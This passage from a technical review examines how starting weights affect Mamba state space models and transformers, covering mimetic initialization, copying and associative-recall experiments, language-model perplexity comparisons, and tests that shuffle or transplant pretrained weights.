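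$$y_3=C_3^T\big(\bar B_3x_3+\bar A_3\bar B_2x_2+\bar A_3\bar A_2\bar B_1x_1\big).$$

This is a weighted sum of the inputs so far. The weights for all pairs of tokens form a matrix that plays the same role as an attention map, as *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (2024) pointed out:

$$M_{ij}=C_i^T\,\bar A_i\bar A_{i-1}\cdots\bar A_{j+1}\,\bar B_j\qquad\text{for } j\le i.$$

The product of decays limits how far back the layer can retrieve information. If each step keeps 90% of the state, only 0.5% of a token's contribution is left after 50 steps, compared with 95% if each step keeps 99.9%.

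Mamba computes these quantities from the token's full vector $u_t$, using a step size $\Delta_t$:

$$\Delta_t=\operatorname{softplus}(W_\Delta u_t+b_\Delta),\qquad \bar A_t=\exp(\Delta_tA),\qquad \bar B_t=\Delta_tW_Bu_t,\qquad C_t=W_Cu_t.$$

Softplus is a smooth function that keeps the step size positive, and $A$ is negative. Three steps turn the layer into linear attention, which is attention without the softmax.

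1. Set $W_\Delta$ close to zero and $b_\Delta$ to 0.54. Since $\operatorname{softplus}(0.54)\approx1$, the step size is about 1 for every token and channel, and $\bar B_t$ is simply $W_Bu_t$.
2. Mamba stores $A$ as $-\exp(A_{\log})$. Replace this with $-\exp(-cA_{\log})$, where $c$ is 2, 4 or 8, so that $A$ is close to zero and the decay close to 1. With $A_{\log}=1$ and $c=8$, for instance, 72% of a token's contribution survives 1,000 steps.
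3. The decays now drop out of the matrix, which leaves

$$M_{ij}\approx(W_Cu_i)^T(W_Bu_j)=u_i^TW_C^TW_Bu_j.$$

$W_C$ produces the queries and $W_B$ the keys, so $W_C^TW_B$ corresponds to the query-key product of an attention head. Trockman and colleagues make this product resemble the identity, as in the recipe for vision transformers.

This helps with copying. For example, after "abc", a delimiter and a second "a", the model must produce "b". Trockman and colleagues assume that earlier layers have added position vectors, so that the first three letters carry $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$, and the second "a" carries $p_2$, the position of the letter to be copied next. If $W_C^TW_B$ is the identity, the second "a" scores highly against "b" because both contain $p_2$, and the layer retrieves "b". With independent random matrices, the shared position vector would give "b" no systematic advantage.

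The argument leaves out that the second "a" also resembles the first "a", which could therefore score just as highly. To prevent this, the earlier layers must make positions count for more than letters. So the network still has to learn what to match, even though its starting weights supply the matching operation.

The state has fewer dimensions than the token's vector, so the product of $W_C$ and $W_B$ can only approximate the identity. Trockman and colleagues also avoid making the two matrices equal by averaging $W_B$ with an independent random matrix to get $W_C$. This gives corresponding entries a correlation of about 0.7.

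*Attention to Mamba* (2026) later used the equivalence with linear attention to convert transformers into Mamba models. It first trains linear attention to replace the transformer's softmax attention, then initializes Mamba layers from the result.

### Which parts of the scheme mattered

The fourth component is the initialization of a short convolution before the state space operation, which mixes each token with the few preceding ones. Trockman and colleagues start this convolution as the identity, so tokens initially pass through unmixed. They tested all 16 combinations of the four components in 24-layer networks, with ten seeds. The networks trained on 50-character strings and had to copy strings of 50, 100 and 300 characters.

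| Component | Mamba 1 | Mamba 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Decay near 1 | Clear gain | Clear gain |
| Step size near 1 | No apparent benefit | No separate effect reported |
| Correlated $W_C$ and $W_B$ | Tiny gain | Gain alone, and more with decay near 1 |
| Identity convolution | Somewhat harmful | Large further gain, often to 100% accuracy |

They used the first three components for Mamba 1 and all four for Mamba 2. They attribute the difference to two changes in Mamba 2, which removes the linear layers between the convolution and the state space operation and splits that operation into several heads.

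Decay is the only component with a clear effect in both versions. *Autocorrelation Matters* (2024) gives evidence that decay also matters in S4D, an older state space model. Starting a suitable fraction of S4D's state vectors with no decay gave better results than the default on a set of long-sequence tasks.

### Copying and recall from scratch

With this initialization, a four-layer Mamba learned within a few hundred steps to copy, with reasonable accuracy, strings twice as long as those it had trained on. Jelassi and colleagues had needed tens of thousands of steps. Changing only the fourth layer of an eight-layer Mamba produced large gains in copying, copying in reverse, sorting and associative recall. In associative recall, the model reads pairs such as "a1 b2 c3" and must return the right value for each key that follows. After training, the altered layer's map resembled that of the attention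 head in the hybrid, most clearly for the two copying tasks.

The altered layer was slightly better than linear attention. A linear attention layer with a head dimension of 32 came close to a Mamba layer with a state size of 32. But raising the head dimension to 1,024 barely helped, while doubling Mamba's state size to 64 clearly improved copying of longer strings.

Varying the state size of Mamba 2 gives the most direct evidence about capacity. After training on strings of 50 characters, networks with a state size of 32 that used the scheme generalized to longer strings about as well as networks with a state size of 512 that didn't. A larger state hardly increased the length a network could copy when it started from default weights, but steadily increased that length under the scheme, as one would expect if capacity had become the main constraint.

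The scheme also helped networks learn from longer training strings. A two-layer Mamba 2 with default initial weights struggled to copy even 1,000 characters, but with the scheme it could fit strings of around 4,000. In associative recall, the limit rose from about 900 to at least 1,800. These figures are for strings of the lengths used in training. Networks with the scheme often handled strings twice the training length but still generalized poorly to much longer ones.

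Most of these runs lasted 5,000 steps and used five seeds, and the team tried only three learning rates. That could have put the default networks at a disadvantage. In *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025) found in more than 3,000 experiments that Mamba learns recall and copying only within a narrow range of learning rates, which earlier studies had often missed. With finer tuning, Mamba solved recall tasks it had previously failed. Copying also depended on the network's shape. A Mamba with 150 million parameters and 24 narrow layers copied 16% of strings correctly, while one with the same number of parameters and 12 wider layers copied all of them.

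Some of the scheme's advantage might therefore disappear with better tuning. But Okpekpe and Orvieto's results support the conclusion that tests starting from default weights had underestimated Mamba. *Never Train from Scratch* reached a similar conclusion about transformers, which had appeared weaker than state space models on long-sequence benchmarks. Pretraining both kinds of model on the task's own data nearly closed the gap.

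Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026) showed in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* that the state must grow in proportion to the number of facts and the logarithm of the vocabulary size, whatever the starting weights.

### The same pattern in pretrained layers

If poor starting weights keep Mamba from learning to copy, pretraining on text should also help. Trockman and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained Mamba with 130 million parameters on copying and associative recall, using 50-character strings. It generalized well to longer strings, and a network trained from scratch with the scheme did nearly as well, especially on the shorter ones. The pretrained model had an advantage because it had already trained on sequences of more than 1,000 tokens. The scheme therefore seems to recover much of what pretraining contributes to these two tasks, although it contains no knowledge of language.

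The team then looked for the source of the benefit inside a pretrained 48-layer Mamba. For each layer, they initialized all 12 layers of a student model with that layer's weights and trained the student to copy. Many of the 48 layers made copying easier to learn, but a few helped more than the rest, especially layer 31. This layer already had the pattern that the scheme imitates, with almost no decay and correlated $W_C$ and $W_B$. Other layers only mixed each token with its neighbours and helped less.

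The students received all the trained values of a layer, so this experiment alone cannot show that the pattern was what made layer 31 useful. The from-scratch results strengthen the argument, because those networks had the pattern but none of the trained values.

Training can also produce parts of the pattern in much simpler settings. In *Trained Mamba Emulates Online Gradient Descent in In-Context Linear Regression* (2025), a small Mamba learned to fit a line to examples in its input, and the product of its $C$ and $B$ weights went from random to diagonal. Koren and colleagues found a related structure in simplified one-layer Mambas trained on associative recall. They explained these networks with a circuit that has no decay and uses the same matrix for keys and queries.

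But the convolution has a different role in their circuit than in the scheme. To answer "b" with "2" after reading "a1 b2", the layer must store "2" under the token before it. The convolution makes that previous token available, and recall failed completely when Koren and colleagues removed it. A convolution that starts as the identity passes on only the current token, so the network has to learn the shift or perform it in another layer. Researchers disagree about how much Mamba needs the convolution. When Okpekpe and Orvieto removed it from a well-tuned Mamba, accuracy fell by only one point. Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, found that removing it from a small version of Mamba 2 lowered accuracy by more than 40 points, even after they tuned the learning rate.

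### Why decay delays retrieval

Tong, Lotfi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Importance of Gating*, explain why the starting decay has such a large effect. They consider a task with $P$ items that each have a usual label, which is flipped with probability $\epsilon$ in any given example. A network can memorize the usual labels and be right most of the time, or read the current label from its input and always be right. Let $\alpha$ be the fraction of a label's signal that survives until the question. At the start of training, the network's tendency to retrieve grows faster than its tendency to memorize by a factor of

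$$\frac{P\alpha^2}{(1-2\epsilon)(1+\alpha)^2}.$$

With 100 items and a 10% chance of flipping, retrieval grows about 14 times faster than memorization if half the signal survives, but memorization grows about 80 times faster than retrieval if only 1% survives. The simplified network in this analysis eventually learns to retrieve in either case, but when $\alpha$ is small the delay is roughly proportional to $1/(\alpha\log(1/\alpha))$. In experiments with up to 512 pairs, Mambas that started with strong decay still relied on memorization when training ended.

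With weak decay, every irrelevant token stays in the state and adds noise, so in the theory accuracy falls towards chance as the input grows. Networks that started with stronger decay performed better on inputs longer than those in training, provided the relevant item was near the end. Weak decay may be one reason why networks with the mimetic scheme do poorly far beyond their training length.

Tong and colleagues also weakened or strengthened the learned decay in pretrained Mambas with 1.5 billion parameters, then fine-tuned the models to choose software tools from a list. Models with weaker decay were moderately more accurate and made fewer calls to tools not on the list. Changing the decay had no visible effect on how well the models handled longer lists. This experiment goes beyond synthetic tasks, but it tests only one part of the scheme, and only in pretrained models.

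### Large models and hybrids

Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, measured how much a single layer can learn to hold at the size used in a language model. They tested six designs, linear attention and its relatives, that update a fixed-size state much as Mamba does. All six had states of the same size, and each layer had to reproduce 4,096 random tokens. The two designs without decay got 91% and 90% right, and the two with one decay per head got 88% and 84%. The two with a separate decay for every channel got only 67% and 49%, because many channels never learned to keep their contents.

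Ordinary language-model training left much of this capacity unused. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained models with about 340 million parameters on web text, then tested them on repeating passages of 2,048 tokens. A transformer predicted 95% of the repeated tokens correctly. DeltaNet, one of the designs without decay, predicted only 56%, and it could have guessed many of those from the wording alone. After fine-tuning on copying, it reached 99.8% on passages twice as long. Decay therefore cannot explain its failure before fine-tuning. Lindqvist and Orvieto point instead to the training text, where only 1.7% of tokens complete a rare word pair that has already appeared in the same input, so there is little pressure to learn retrieval.

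Changing the training can also help without changing the starting weights. Boesch and Wee trained small networks to retrieve one of four pairs after a long stretch of distractors. Gradually lengthening that stretch during training raised the share of successful seeds from one in ten to seven in ten. Such large differences between seeds are a reason for caution about results based on five seeds.

Larger pretrained Mambas also have a recall problem that neither the starting decay nor the size of the state explains. In *Beyond State Capacity*, Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) tested two Mamba-2 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters by giving them a name and then a phone book in which to look up its number. Because the name came first, the models needed to remember only one number, yet they often failed. Marking the right entry with an extra word more than doubled one model's accuracy on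 long phone books.

The step size acts as a gate that controls how strongly each token enters the state. Without the marker, nearly ten layers passed before a token's vector clearly showed that its entry was the one requested, and the gates took several more layers to respond. By then, the number had already passed through many of the layers that should have stored it. When Yarden and colleagues raised the gates for the digits of the right number, accuracy became almost perfect. The mimetic scheme starts with nearly the same step size for every token, so it leaves this selection entirely to training.

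Many recent models avoid the problem by combining state space layers with a few attention layers. A hybrid with 8 billion parameters in *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024) looked up phone numbers almost perfectly within its training length. The attention layers do most of the retrieval. In *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (2025), disabling nine attention heads in the hybrid Zamba2-7B cut its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, from 64.3% to 34.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Its accuracy on other knowledge tasks hardly changed, so the heads seem to matter for retrieving the answer from the prompt. According to *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026), the state space layers in hybrids also contribute to retrieval by helping build the query that the attention layers then look up.

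## Tests in language models

Copying and recall are artificial tasks, and starting weights that help with them may do little for ordinary text. Researchers have tried starting language models of up to 1.7 billion parameters with weights that imitate trained ones, and performance has improved slightly, stayed the same or got worse.

Most of these tests report perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain, on average, as if choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Perplexity depends heavily on the text and on how it is split into tokens, so relative changes are more informative than absolute ones when comparing results across datasets. A drop of 0.01 in the loss lowers perplexity by about 1%.

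### Penn Treebank and WikiText

Trockman and Kolter included three language experiments in their 2023 paper on attention. They trained a 12-layer transformer for 100 epochs on Penn Treebank, a collection of news text with about a million words, and a 16-layer one for 50 epochs on WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles about 110 times larger. Both models used sinusoidal position embeddings, as in the vision experiments. They found the constants $\alpha_1=0$, $\beta_1=0.5$ and $\alpha_2=\beta_2=0.2$ by a search on the character-level version of Penn Treebank and reused them for the other two tasks. With $\alpha_1=0$, the query-key product has no random part, so every head starts from the same target, half the identity matrix.

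| Task | Measure | Ordinary start | Mimetic recipe | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank, characters | Bits per character | 1.233 | 1.210 | −1.9% |
| Penn Treebank, words | Perplexity | 84.84 | 82.34 | −2.9% |
| WikiText-103 | Perplexity | 28.87 | 28.21 | −2.3% |

Trockman and Kolter consider the WikiText gain more significant and see it as a sign that the recipe helps larger models more. In relative terms, however, the WikiText gain is smaller than the gain on word-level Penn Treebank. They do not report variation between runs for any of these figures.

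They also point out that the recipe sets only a small part of the WikiText model, because word embeddings hold so many of its weights. One vector of 410 numbers for each of the roughly 268,000 words in WikiText-103 would make 110 million weights, compared with about 11 million in the attention layers. The size of the embeddings probably isn't the main reason for the small gain, since the recipe did no better on WikiText or web text in later models whose embeddings hold a smaller share of the weights.

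The recipe in these tests imitates vision transformers, not language models. The signs of the two diagonals are often reversed in GPT-2. Trockman and Kolter tried copying GPT-2's features, such as its positive value-projection diagonal, but this did not improve results, so they kept the signs from vision transformers. Any benefit from the recipe therefore did not come from a closer resemblance to a trained language model.

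### From 400 million to 1.7 billion parameters

Lee, Han and colleagues make a much stricter comparison in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*. They mainly study pre-pre-training, a short phase of training on synthetic data before the ordinary training on text. The data are sequences of $12\times12$ grids whose cells each have one of ten states. A small network with random weights, different for each sequence, computes every cell's next state from its $3\times3$ neighbourhood. The language model reads the grids as a string of tokens and predicts the next token, so it has to infer the rule from the earlier grids. After about 164 million tokens, Lee and colleagues replace the model's embedding and output layers and train it on text.

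To test whether a better initialization could replace this phase, they trained models with 400 million parameters on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. One control used the mimetic recipe. Another used random weights that matched only first-order statistics, such as averages, of the weights trained on automata. The recovered share in this table is measured against the gain from training on automata, not the gain from pretraining on text.

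| Starting weights | Perplexity | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 17.83 | 0% |
| Mimetic recipe | 17.81 | 1% |
| First-order statistics | 17.77 | 4% |
| Trained on cellular automata | 16.32 | 100% |

The mimetic share, for instance, is $(17.83-17.81)/(17.83-16.32)=0.02/1.51$. Lee and colleagues chose $\alpha_1,\alpha_2,\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ from the values 0, 0.2 and 0.5 and reported the best configuration they found, which if anything favours the recipe. They ran at least two seeds for each control. In their 1.6-billion-parameter models, perplexity from random weights varied by about 0.02 between seeds, so the 0.02 gain may only reflect variation between seeds.

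The 4% for simple statistics is far below the 39% that Wu and colleagues recovered in T5, whose default scales were poor. In GPT-2, *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines* (2021) had already found that the mean and standard deviation of each layer could not recover the benefit of language pretraining for other kinds of tasks.

Saratchandran and Lucey tested mimetic initialization and their own "conditioned" initialization in larger models. The conditioned version starts the query and key weights as independent matrices with perpendicular columns. They trained GPT-2 models on WikiText-103 and on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. The table gives the perplexities.

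| Model and text | Ordinary start | Mimetic recipe | Conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller GPT-2, TinyStories | 2.47 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| 472 million parameters, TinyStories | 2.39 | 2.32 | 2.20 |
| 472 million parameters, WikiText-103 | 44.2 | 43.8 | 42.7 |
| 1.72 billion parameters, TinyStories | 4.15 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| 1.72 billion parameters, WikiText-103 | 48.1 | 48.5 | 46.9 |

The recipe lowered perplexity by about 3% on TinyStories and 1% on WikiText-103 in models with up to 472 million parameters, but raised it by 2% and 1%, respectively, in the largest models. The largest models overfitted under every initialization and did worse than the smaller ones because both datasets are far too small for them. Their results therefore don't show how the recipe would affect large models trained on enough text.

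The results were similar outside GPT-2. Crammed BERT is a version of BERT designed to be trained on a single GPU in a day. The recipe raised its average score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, from 78.6 to 78.9, while the conditioned initialization reached 79.6. In a transformer for long inputs, the recipe improved accuracy on classifying and matching texts by at most 0.2 points.

The conditioned initialization beat the mimetic recipe in all of these tests and lowered perplexity by 2% to 8% compared with ordinary weights. The starting weights of attention layers evidently can matter in language models, at least on small datasets, but the particular pattern copied from vision transformers adds little.

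Other simple choices can have effects of this size. *Multi-Head Low-Rank Attention* (2026) compared initializing the output matrices of attention layers and MLPs with zeros and with the usual random values. With zeros, each layer initially adds nothing to its input. In models with standard attention, zeros lowered average perplexity on seven datasets from 14.09 to 13.86, or 1.7%. In two variants where heads share keys and values, the change was at most 0.2% in either direction.

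### Imitating the size and spectrum of trained matrices

Garbers and Oh found that trained GPT-2 models share trends in the size and effective rank of their matrices, so they built these trends into the starting weights of a 24-layer GPT-2. They then trained each model for about one pass through 6 billion tokens of text.

Their three schemes build on one another. The simplest, "magnitude", gives each type of matrix its own scale in each layer. Matrices that write into a token's vector start larger in later layers, for example, and those that compute queries, keys and values start smaller. The next scheme also makes the singular values decay. It multiplies the $i$-th of $n$ singular values by

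$$\exp\Big(-5(1-z)\frac{i}{n}\Big),$$

where $z$ is the layer's relative depth, and then restores the matrix to its target size. The last scheme, "realistic scale", additionally adjusts each type of matrix towards the absolute size seen in trained models.

If $z$ runs from 0 in the first layer to 1 in the last, the formula shrinks the smallest singular value to 0.7% of its original size in the first layer and leaves it unchanged in the last. Effective rank in trained models drops in the last few layers, so the formula as printed would reverse this trend with depth. A failure of the two schemes that use it is therefore weaker evidence against imitating the spectrum than if the formula matched the trend.

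Garbers and Oh compared the schemes with standard weights, two cruder changes of scale, and the weights of a Chinese GPT-2. They replaced only the Chinese model's token embeddings, because the new model had an English tokenizer. BLiMP is a grammar test in which the model must assign a higher probability to the correct sentence of a pair.

| Starting weights | Validation perplexity | Perplexity on OpenWebText | Perplexity on WikiText-103 | BLiMP (%) |
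|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 21.68 | 30.3 | 51.9 | 80.0 |
| Magnitude | 22.06 | 31.2 | 51.3 | 76.2 |
| Magnitude and spectrum | 22.24 | 31.5 | 53.8 | 80.6 |
| Realistic scale | 21.93 | 31.2 | 52.1 | 80.0 |
| Four times the standard deviation | 22.20 | 31.3 | 51.9 | 80.9 |
| No reduced scale for writing matrices | 21.95 | 31.0 | 53.2 | 80.8 |
| Chinese GPT-2 | 21.68 | 30.7 | 49.4 | 80.9 |

All three imitations raised validation perplexity by 1.2% to 2.6%, about as much as the cruder changes did. Every run used the same seed, so the ranking of the schemes means little, and Garbers and Oh put more trust in the overall negative result than in small differences.

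The reused Chinese weights only tied with standard ones on validation perplexity. Calculating the recovered share would therefore mean dividing by zero, so this measure cannot show how much of pretraining's benefit the copied trends leave out. On WikiText-103, the Chinese weights lowered perplexity by 2.5. The magnitude scheme recovered 0.6 of that, or 24%, while the other two schemes raised perplexity. The 24% is weak evidence, given the single seed and the conflicting results on the other texts.

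Lee and colleagues also found little difference between starting from text-trained weights and starting from random ones. After pre-pre-training on web text, their model with 1.6 billion parameters reached a final perplexity on OpenWebText of 14.66 or 14.69, depending on the source, compared with 14.66 from random weights. Pre-pre-training on automata instead lowered it to 13.82. Weights trained on text are thus not always a useful starting point for more training on text, at least once the embeddings have been replaced.

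### Why the gains are small

Language models usually train on far more data than the vision models that benefited from the recipe, so they may quickly learn any useful pattern on their own. In their later paper on MLPs, Trockman and Kolter suspect that mimetic initialization matters most when data are limited. The results for text loosely fit this idea. The recipe lowered perplexity by 2.9% on a million words, 2.3% on about 100 million and 0.1% on OpenWebText, which has billions of tokens. But the three models also differed in size, architecture and number of epochs, and none of these studies trained the same language model on different amounts of text. When Trockman and Kolter varied the amount of data for vision models, the gain did not grow as the training set shrank.

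Training on a lot of text does not always erase the advantage of better starting weights. On a collection of educational web pages, starting from weights trained on cellular automata lowered perplexity by 4% in a model with 1.6 billion parameters and by 6% in one with 3 billion, which trained on 98 billion tokens. Abundant data may still have affected the mimetic results, but that is a conjecture, and it cannot fully explain why simple patterns fail where trained weights succeed.

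Position encodings are another possible cause. In vision, the recipe makes attention local only with sinusoidal embeddings added to the tokens. Doubling the size of those embeddings raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about half a point. GPT-2 normally adds position embeddings too, but they start out random. Llama-type models, such as the one Lee and colleagues trained, add nothing to the tokens. They instead rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, so the score becomes

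$$x_iW_QR_{i-j}W_K^Tx_j^T,$$

where $R_{i-j}$ is a rotation set by the distance between the tokens. If the query-key product is close to the identity, the score between two copies of the same token tends to fall with distance, by the same cosine rule as for sinusoidal embeddings. Two unrelated tokens, however, score zero on average at any distance. The recipe would therefore favour nearby copies of the same token, without the general preference for neighbours that helps in vision.

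This argument follows from the formulas, but these studies did not test it by switching the position encoding in one language model. It also can't explain why Trockman and Kolter's language models, which had sinusoidal embeddings, gained only 2% to 3%, about as much as the GPT-2 models on TinyStories.

The direction of prediction may matter as well. Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025), in *The underlying structures of self-attention*, analysed how training changes the query-key product. When token $j$ helps predict token $i$, the update adds a multiple of the matrix $x_i^Tx_j$, with tokens written as rows. BERT-style training predicts hidden tokens from both sides, so each pair contributes in both directions. If $x_1=(1,0)$ and $x_2=(0,1)$, the two contributions are proportional to

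$$x_2^Tx_1=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad\text{and}\qquad x_1^Tx_2=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

When the two contributions have similar multipliers, their sum is nearly symmetric. GPT-style training predicts each token only from earlier ones, so one of the contributions is missing.

Saponati and colleagues found the expected difference in many pretrained models. Query-key products were more symmetric in BERT-style models, while in GPT-style models a few columns were much larger than the rest. Initializing BERT-style models with symmetric products also improved their performance on language tasks. The identity matrix is symmetric, so the mimetic recipe may suit GPT-style models less well. This is conjecture, and the recipe's gain of 0.3 points in Crammed BERT gives it little support.

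Badly chosen constants are a less likely explanation, because Lee and colleagues tested several. Their grid included the values Trockman and Kolter found for language, and they also tuned training settings such as the learning rate. However, they did not test values above 0.5, such as the 0.7 used for queries and keys in vision.

Standard architectures can also hide the benefit of a good initialization. In *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models*, Hang, Yao and colleagues (2026) drew each weight with standard deviation $d^{-\gamma}$, where $d$ is the number of inputs. They compared the usual $\gamma=0.5$ with $\gamma=1$, which makes the weights about 45 times smaller when there are 2,048 inputs. The smaller weights lowered the loss by about 0.05 in a model with 100 million parameters but by only 0.003 in one with 1.5 billion.

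Hang and colleagues traced the shrinking gain to the normalization layers and the attention heads. Normalization layers divide by $\sqrt{s^2+\varepsilon}$, where $s^2$ is the average square of the signal and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With $\gamma=1$, $s^2$ starts at around $2.4\times10^{-7}$, far below the usual $\varepsilon$ of $10^{-5}$, so the layer no longer scales the signal to a standard size. Reducing $\varepsilon$ to $10^{-12}$ lowered the loss of the 1.5-billion-parameter model by 0.038 with small weights and by 0.001 with standard ones. Small weights also made the model put too much attention on the first token. Adding a learned gate to each head's output reduced this excess attention and lowered the loss by another 0.047, compared with 0.004 for standard weights.

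These figures imply that, after both changes, small weights led by roughly 0.08, or 8% in perplexity. So a change that looked useless at 1.5 billion parameters helped in a slightly different architecture. Something similar could be true of the mimetic recipe, but Hang and colleagues tested only the scale of the weights. In their models, the better starting weights also looked less like trained ones. The matrices first collapsed onto a few directions and only later developed richer structure, so it is not always best to start with weights that resemble trained ones.

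The explanation with the most experimental support is that the benefit depends on specific directions in the weights, which simple statistics and formulas don't capture. Lee and colleagues recovered only 4% of the automata's benefit from first-order statistics. In *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), shuffling the weights within each layer after training on other kinds of synthetic data removed nearly all of the benefit, except in models trained on sorting. Garbers and Oh also suspect that the directions of the singular vectors matter, but they did not test this.

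Induction heads are an example of structure that depends on directions. After reading "A B" and later another "A", an induction head attends to the "B" and helps predict it again. This usually takes two layers, with a head in the earlier layer writing into the vector for "B" that the previous token was "A", and the induction head in the later layer using that information to find the "B". The induction head's keys must read from the same directions that the earlier head wrote to. If the two heads used independent random directions in a space of 1,024 dimensions, the overlap would typically be about 3%, even if every singular value were correct.

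An identity-like query-key product supplies only part of this mechanism. It lets the second "A" attend to the first, but the model has to predict the token that followed the first "A". Training on automata seems to supply much more. By Lee and colleagues' measure, automata-trained models had 22 times as many heads with an induction head's attention pattern as randomly initialized models. That comparison does not show how much of the gain in perplexity came from these heads.

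## Damaging and transplanting pretrained weights

Copying weight statistics recovered little of the benefit that language models get from synthetic pretraining. Researchers have also taken real pretrained weights and removed or isolated parts of them. If a network keeps its advantage after this damage, the advantage did not depend on what was destroyed.

### What shuffling and noise leave intact

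In *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*, Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) pretrained small transformers on sequences generated by simple rules, then trained them on test tasks. Most of the networks had two layers, four heads per layer and token vectors of 16 numbers. Some rules produced sequences of brackets, either properly nested, as in ([{}]), or paired but not necessarily nested, as in ([{])}. Others required the network to copy a string, remove its duplicates or track a stack, a list that grows and shrinks only at the top. The last rule was Rule 110, a cellular automaton on a row of zeros and ones.

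For each task, the team damaged the best pretrained weights before training on the task. They shuffled the weights within each layer or, in separate runs, added Gaussian noise at three strengths. The table gives average accuracy in percent over ten seeds, and the last column is the recovered share for shuffled weights.

| Task | Random start | Pretrained | Shuffled | Noise 0.01 | Noise 0.05 | Noise 0.10 | Share kept by shuffling |
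|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up one of 30 values | 11.3 | 98.9 | 17.2 | 98.6 | 50.8 | 32.9 | 7% |
| Adding 5-digit numbers | 59.1 | 87.8 | 61.0 | 77.6 | 62.1 | 56.4 | 7% |
| Adding 10-digit numbers, digits reversed | 76.4 | 90.1 | 82.9 | 74.0 | 91.0 | 83.6 | 47% |
| Sorting ten numbers | 82.7 | 98.7 | 94.2 | 96.0 | 71.9 | 37.9 | 72% |
| Predicting the last token of a story passage | 40.2 | 41.6 | 41.1 | 41.5 | 41.1 | 40.2 | 64% |

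The benefit on lookup and ordinary addition clearly depends on the arrangement of the weights, while most of the benefit on sorting comes from their distribution alone. The result for reversed addition is too variable to interpret, since accuracy had a standard deviation of about 23 points between seeds and the middle level of noise appears to do less harm than the lowest. On the story task, the benefit was only 1.4 points before any damage.

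*Procedural Pretraining*, a later paper from the same group, says that shuffling makes performance collapse to the level of a random start, except on sorting. The earlier paper emphasizes the differences between tasks more. The two papers give identical figures for the four algorithmic tasks, so the later one does not independently confirm the earlier results. It also leaves out the story task.

Unlike shuffling, adding noise leaves every weight near its trained value, so it tests how precise the values have to be. But strong noise does not return a network to an ordinary random start. On sorting, networks that started from the noisiest weights ended 45 points below those that started from random weights. The noisiest weights were evidently a bad starting point, so their low score is a poor measure of how much the undamaged weights had contributed.

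Shuffling preserves the mean, the spread and any unusually large values, but it destroys every relation between weights. Suppose a head's query and key matrices are both

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad\text{so that}\qquad W_QW_K^T=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Like then attends to like. Moving the −1 in the key matrix to the lower left corner keeps all four entries but changes the product to

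$$\begin{pmatrix}0&-2\\2&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Shuffling removes the diagonal in the query-key product, breaks up filter covariances, and usually changes the singular values. These are the patterns that a mimetic scheme would keep. If shuffling removes much of the benefit, the scale and distribution of the weights can't be its main source, but a simple correlation among the weights still could be. Testing this would require redrawing the weights with their covariances or query-key products intact, which neither paper did.

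*Procedural Pretraining* also shuffled the data instead of the weights, by scrambling the order of the tokens within each training sequence. Networks pretrained on these sequences scored 10% on lookup, 52% on addition and 70% on sorting, all below networks that started from random weights. On sorting, shuffled weights had still helped when the pretraining data was in order. Even the helpful distribution of weights therefore seems to come from learning structured sequences, and not from training as such.

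### Sharp attention is not enough

Pretraining might also help by making attention more selective in general. *Procedural Pretraining* measured selectivity with entropy, which is low when a head concentrates on a few tokens. In a network pretrained on stacks and then trained on lookup, five of the eight heads had an entropy near 0.8, roughly equivalent to spreading attention evenly over 2 tokens. The other three had an entropy near 3.0, roughly equivalent to spreading it evenly over 20.

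Transplanting only the three sharpest heads into a new network helped as much as transplanting all the attention layers, and sometimes more. The three most diffuse heads did no better than random ones. The network with the sharp heads also did far better than one trained without pretraining on the lookup task, but with a penalty that pushed three of its heads towards an entropy of 0.8.

A head can have very low entropy and still attend to the wrong token, so low entropy may just result from a useful head having learned which token to attend to. The penalty could also have fixed the heads on the wrong tokens before they had learned the right ones. Because the penalty applied throughout training, the experiment does not quite test the effect of starting with sharp attention.

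### Attention layers or MLPs

The same group transplanted either the attention layers or the MLPs of a pretrained network, initialized everything else randomly, and then trained the whole network on the new task. The table gives some of the results, again as average accuracy in percent.

| Pretraining rule | Test task | Random start | All weights | Attention only | MLPs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
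| Copying | Lookup | 11.3 | 18.8 | 99.0 | 7.0 |
| Stack | Lookup | 11.3 | 55.2 | 98.9 | 7.1 |
| Nested brackets, 4 kinds | Lookup | 11.3 | 98.3 | 11.6 | 8.7 |
| Removing duplicates | Addition | 59.1 | 53.4 | 81.1 | 59.6 |
| Nested brackets, 16 kinds | Addition | 59.1 | 87.8 | 59.2 | 60.0 |
| Rule 110 | Reversed addition | 76.4 | 91.1 | 75.5 | 70.5 |
| Removing duplicates | Sorting | 82.7 | 93.5 | 98.1 | 73.5 |

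After pretraining on copying, transferring only the attention layers gave a lookup score 80 points higher than transferring the whole network. The other weights had apparently adapted so closely to copying that they interfered with lookup. Full pretraining can therefore be a poor baseline for calculating the share of the benefit recovered, since transferring part of a network may work much better than transferring all of it.

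Nested brackets had the opposite result. Transferring the full set of weights worked very well, but transferring only the attention layers or only the MLPs didn't help much. The two may only work together, but a full transfer can also include the position embeddings, which both partial transfers left out, so those could explain the difference instead.

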